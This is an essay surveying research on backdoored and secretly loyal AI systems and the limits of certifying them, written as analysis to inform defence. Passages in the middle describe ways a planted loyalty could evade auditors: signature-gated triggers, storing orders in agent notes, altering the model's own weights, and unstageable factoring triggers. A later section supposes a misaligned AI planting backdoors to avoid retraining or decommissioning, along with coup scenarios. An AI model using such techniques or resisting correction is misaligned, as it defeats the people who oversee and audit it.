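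Pichler and colleagues studied how much an auditor has to know. In their setup, a coin toss decides whether an attacker replaces a fraction of the training examples with examples from a different distribution. The auditor has to work out which way the coin fell. They compare auditors who receive:

- the trained weights and some fresh clean examples;
- the training data and some fresh clean examples;
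- the training data and the exact distribution of clean examples;
- the training data and the exact distributions of both clean and poisoned examples.

An auditor who knows both distributions has a standard statistical problem with a known best solution. If 1% of the examples are poisoned and clean data never contains anything like them, a training set of 500 has a 99.3% chance of including at least one poisoned example, which she will recognise.

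Without the poisoned distribution, the auditor needs a test that works against every attacker. Pichler and colleagues prove that no such test beats guessing when the number of possible examples is unlimited, even if the clean and poisoned distributions barely overlap. When the number is finite, the training set must contain at least roughly as many examples as the square root of that number. The reason resembles the birthday problem. Suppose clean examples are spread evenly over ten million possibilities and the attacker's come from a secret list of 10,000 of them. Each poisoned example looks like a clean one, so the auditor can detect the list only when the same example turns up twice, which takes about a hundred draws.

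For real kinds of data, the required training set soon becomes impractically large. To keep the error rate at 10%, a universal detector would need at least about ten training examples for a simple table of flower measurements, 100,000 for heart-disease records and 10¹¹⁶ for small black-and-white images of digits.

This bound is pessimistic because the proof allows the clean data to have arbitrarily little structure. Real photographs have structure, and Pichler and colleagues accept that detectors can work in particular settings. They conclude that a detector has to make assumptions about the attacker or the data, and that researchers should test detectors against attackers who can adapt to them. A bank can accept such assumptions, but someone certifying a controlling AI would have to publish them, and someone planting a backdoor could then choose a method that violates them.

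The lack of a population of honest frontier models weakens both sides' arguments about certifying one. No theorem shows that a frontier model with a planted backdoor would look like an honest one, because nobody has defined what honest ones look like. But an inspector also can't establish her test's false-alarm rate. To be 95% confident that the test passes at least 95% of honest models, she would have to try it on 59 of them without a false alarm. She could use smaller models trained by the same recipe, but she would have to assume that the false-alarm rate stayed the same at full size.

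### Hard cases and the case at hand

The theorems show that some models defeat every efficient test, but not that any particular model does. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) claims more broadly that certifying an AI's alignment across open-ended use is generally infeasible. It relies partly on Agarwal's result that the worst-case limits on verifying networks and programs also apply to alignment properties.

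A problem that is hard in the worst case can still have many easy cases. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it stops, but a loop that counts to ten clearly does. An inspector could likewise certify only models designed to be easy to check and refuse the rest. Honest developers would then have to build models that way, which might make the models less capable. Nobody yet knows how to build a system that is both easy to check and capable of running a government.

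The cryptographic theorems are more worrying because, although hard cases for certification could be rare among ordinary networks, someone planting a backdoor can use digital signatures to create one at will. Hoping to avoid such cases in practice is therefore reasonable only for a model that nobody has tampered with.

### From a trigger to a goal

Most of the theorems concern a classifier and a person with a backdoor key who supplies its inputs. A hidden objective in a controlling AI would have to work differently, at least in part. Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, sort secret loyalties by how broad the activating conditions are and how much freedom the model has in choosing its actions:

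| | The planter fixes the action | The model chooses the action |
|---|---|---|
| A narrow trigger activates the loyalty | A classifier approves any loan application with a valid signature | A signed order makes an assistant work for one minister by whatever means it finds |
| The model looks for opportunities itself | A system deletes incriminating passages about the minister from every report | A planning system weighs each decision by what it would do for the minister |

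A loyalty that is always active cannot easily be undetectable in the theorems' sense, because a model with a planted loyalty must be hard to distinguish from an honest one on ordinary inputs. Suppose a planning system should favour the minister's region in 50% of close decisions but actually does so in 60%. An auditor who knew the honest rate would need only about 100 close decisions to notice. If the system favoured the region in 51%, she would need about 10,000. The stronger the bias, the fewer decisions she needs to detect it. But nobody knows the honest rate for a government's plans, because people disagree about what good decisions look like, so such a loyalty would need no cryptography to go undetected.

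The theorems apply much more closely to an assistant that serves the minister only after a signed order. It can behave honestly through years of testing, and someone who planted the backdoor to seize power may need to trigger it only once. The trigger described by Kalavasis and colleagues can switch on a second model, which could pursue any goal its designer knew how to train.

The theorems do not show how to turn one trigger into a lasting goal. A network treats each input separately, so answering a triggered input has no effect on how it answers the next. An agent would have to keep the planter's signed order in its notes and reread it at every step. The planter would have to sign only the order, because a signature over the whole input would stop being valid as the notes changed. Anyone who intercepted the signed order could then activate other copies of the model, though only to carry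 out that order. The agent's notes would also contain a long, random-looking string, which an overseer might find or delete. Alternatively, the agent could use its first triggered action to alter its own weights, if it had access to them.

The planter also has to be alive and able to reach the AI when it is time to trigger the backdoor. An AI that decides for itself when to act doesn't need anyone to send it a signal, but an auditor can try to deceive it by staging the situation it is waiting for. Some situations are impossible to stage, such as a news report containing the prime factors of a particular 617-digit number that nobody has factored. The AI can check the factors with one multiplication, but an auditor cannot write a convincing false report without finding them. No key holder is involved, and no behavioural test would set the AI off. Someone who reads the weights might still recognise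 the check, as with a plain signature backdoor.

### Objectives that nobody planted

Christiano and colleagues study backdoors partly as an analogy for deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI learns to cooperate when subtle cues suggest it is in training and not to cooperate when those cues are missing. In their game, the original function corresponds to a fully cooperative model, the altered function to the deceptive one, and the trigger to any input on which the deceptive model stops cooperating. The analogy fits in one important respect, since developers can examine each input to a deployed model as it arrives.

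It fails because the game is winnable only if the trigger is chosen at random. In deceptive alignment, the exceptions come from the network's architecture and training data instead. This undermines the defence of relearning the model many times and taking a vote. If ordinary training produced a deceptive model, 2,000 predictors trained in a similar way could all be deceptive too, and the vote would agree with the suspect model.

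Christiano and colleagues have more hope for defences that examine how a model reaches its answer, such as checking the depth of a decision tree. A defender who could recognise the mechanism a model uses to infer that it is not in training would not need the trigger to be random. They acknowledge that few examples of such defences exist.

They also think ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything like their obfuscated construction, though it might well produce a network that is simply hard to understand. Kaneko's theorem gives another reason to doubt that training alone would build a cryptographic trigger, since some rules are too hard for a model to learn from labelled examples. Christiano and colleagues add that developers can study the whole training process, which may be enough to find a trigger despite any obfuscation.

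An accidental objective has no designer who studied the audits beforehand, which helps the inspector. But there is also no culprit to deter and no tampered record to find. Developers who train their models in similar ways might all end up with the same flaw, whereas someone planting a hidden objective would have to get into each company separately.

An AI that became misaligned by accident could also plant a backdoor deliberately. *AI Integrity* (2026) lists misaligned AI systems as possible attackers alongside nation states, insiders and terrorists. Like a human insider, such a system could have direct access to the training infrastructure and data. A human insider who is caught faces prosecution, while the AI faces retraining, modification or decommissioning, which may be what it was trying to avoid. A sufficiently skilled AI could use any of the methods the theorems describe, so a certificate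 that rules out only human planters would not be enough.

### What permanence adds

In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that advanced AI would make it technically feasible to preserve a detailed set of goals exactly, and to build institutions that pursue them for millions of years or longer. Computers can store information with error correction and copy it without loss. Human regimes lose their founders' aims, open or hidden, as people die or disagree, but AI officials need not age, retire or come to see things differently from their predecessors.

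A hidden objective must survive later training to last. The signature check can do so passively, while a more capable agent might resist actively by behaving as its trainers wish until training ends. Forethought is most concerned about a loyalty that needs no password, where the model uses its full strategic awareness to pursue a hidden goal all the time, for example advancing a person's interests and spreading the same loyalty to other powerful AIs. Forethought expects such attacks to become potentially catastrophic once AI matches human experts at AI research.

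A backdoor must spread to new models to last, because developers replace their models and a successor trained from scratch does not inherit it. An AI that helps train the successor could insert the backdoor again. In a scenario from Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), the head of an AI company replaces staff with obedient AI systems and orders them to make the next generation secretly loyal. Each generation does the same to the next, until loyal systems control military equipment. Forethought says the leaders of such a coup could stay in power indefinitely by having AI systems preserve their goals.

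Small risks accumulate if a model with a hidden loyalty passes it on to its successors. Suppose a company trains 50 models in succession, and each has a 1% chance of having a loyalty planted in it. If loyalties don't spread, the chance that the current model has one stays at 1%. If they spread to every later model, the chance that the fiftieth has one is about 39%. But each transfer also gives defenders another chance to discover the loyalty, because somebody or something has to tamper with the data, the code or the random numbers again. If the chance of discovery is 5% each time, a loyalty has only a 36% chance of getting through 20 transfers unnoticed.

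If control is permanent, people also lose the chance to learn from a failure. A bank that discovers a fraudulent loan can withdraw the classifier, and methods that catch a trigger in use help only if someone can act on the alarm. If the AI controls the police and the courts, there may be nobody who can stop it when an alarm is raised. Years of good behaviour before the handover are weak evidence that the AI is honest, since one waiting for power would behave just as well.

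Spreading power among several AI systems reduces the danger from hidden objectives even when no one can detect them. Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from more than one provider and that no single person direct enough of it to stage a coup. Suppose three models each have an independent 1% chance of containing an undetectable backdoor, and any major action needs the agreement of two. The chance that at least two of them have backdoors is about 0.03%. This calculation fails if the same attacker reached two companies or if similar training gave several models the same accidental goal. Spreading power also requires people to give up the idea of a single controlling AI.

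### How much each position explains

Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted trainer "must" assume the risk of a planted backdoor. The four-step argument supports this conclusion for an inspector who has only the finished model, at least for the kinds of model that their theorems cover. But a backdoor being possible does not make it likely. The inspector's estimate of the probability stays where it was before she examined the model, based on what she believed about the trainer. It could be 50% for a hostile state's model or far below 1% for one that several rivals trained together. The conclusion also doesn't help her choose between two models that could both have backdoors.

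Kwon and colleagues call secret loyalties serious but addressable, mainly because a loyalty has to serve a specific party, which gives defenders something to look for that accidental misalignment does not. Auditors can test a list of suspects one by one. They can also impersonate a suspect, because an AI that serves someone has to learn what that person wants. Both methods work poorly against someone who plants a loyalty carefully, because they can make the AI accept only orders with a valid signature. Such an AI will ignore every impersonator, and if its loyalty stays dormant until a signed order arrives, it will show no favouritism in the meantime. The methods work best against an AI that acts on its loyalty often and on its own judgement, which is also the case where the theorems guarantee the least concealment.

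Ordinary trained-in loyalties arguably matter more than cryptographic ones at present. Questioning did not reveal the loyalties that Lamerton and Roger planted, even though they used no cryptography, and anyone planting a loyalty has little reason to build a difficult cryptographic backdoor while a simpler one goes undetected. Lamerton and Roger recommend monitoring the training data as the first line of defence, which would reduce today's risk more than any advance in the theory.

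That case weakens as audits improve, because planters can change methods. In the earlier example, where nine tenths of the risk came from ordinary plants, better audits lowered the inspector's estimate of the risk from 1% towards 0.1%, but no further. For most uses of AI, removing that nine tenths is what matters. A state deciding whether to accept a rival's military AI, or a public deciding whether to give an AI power it can never take back, must also decide whether to accept the remaining 0.1% risk.
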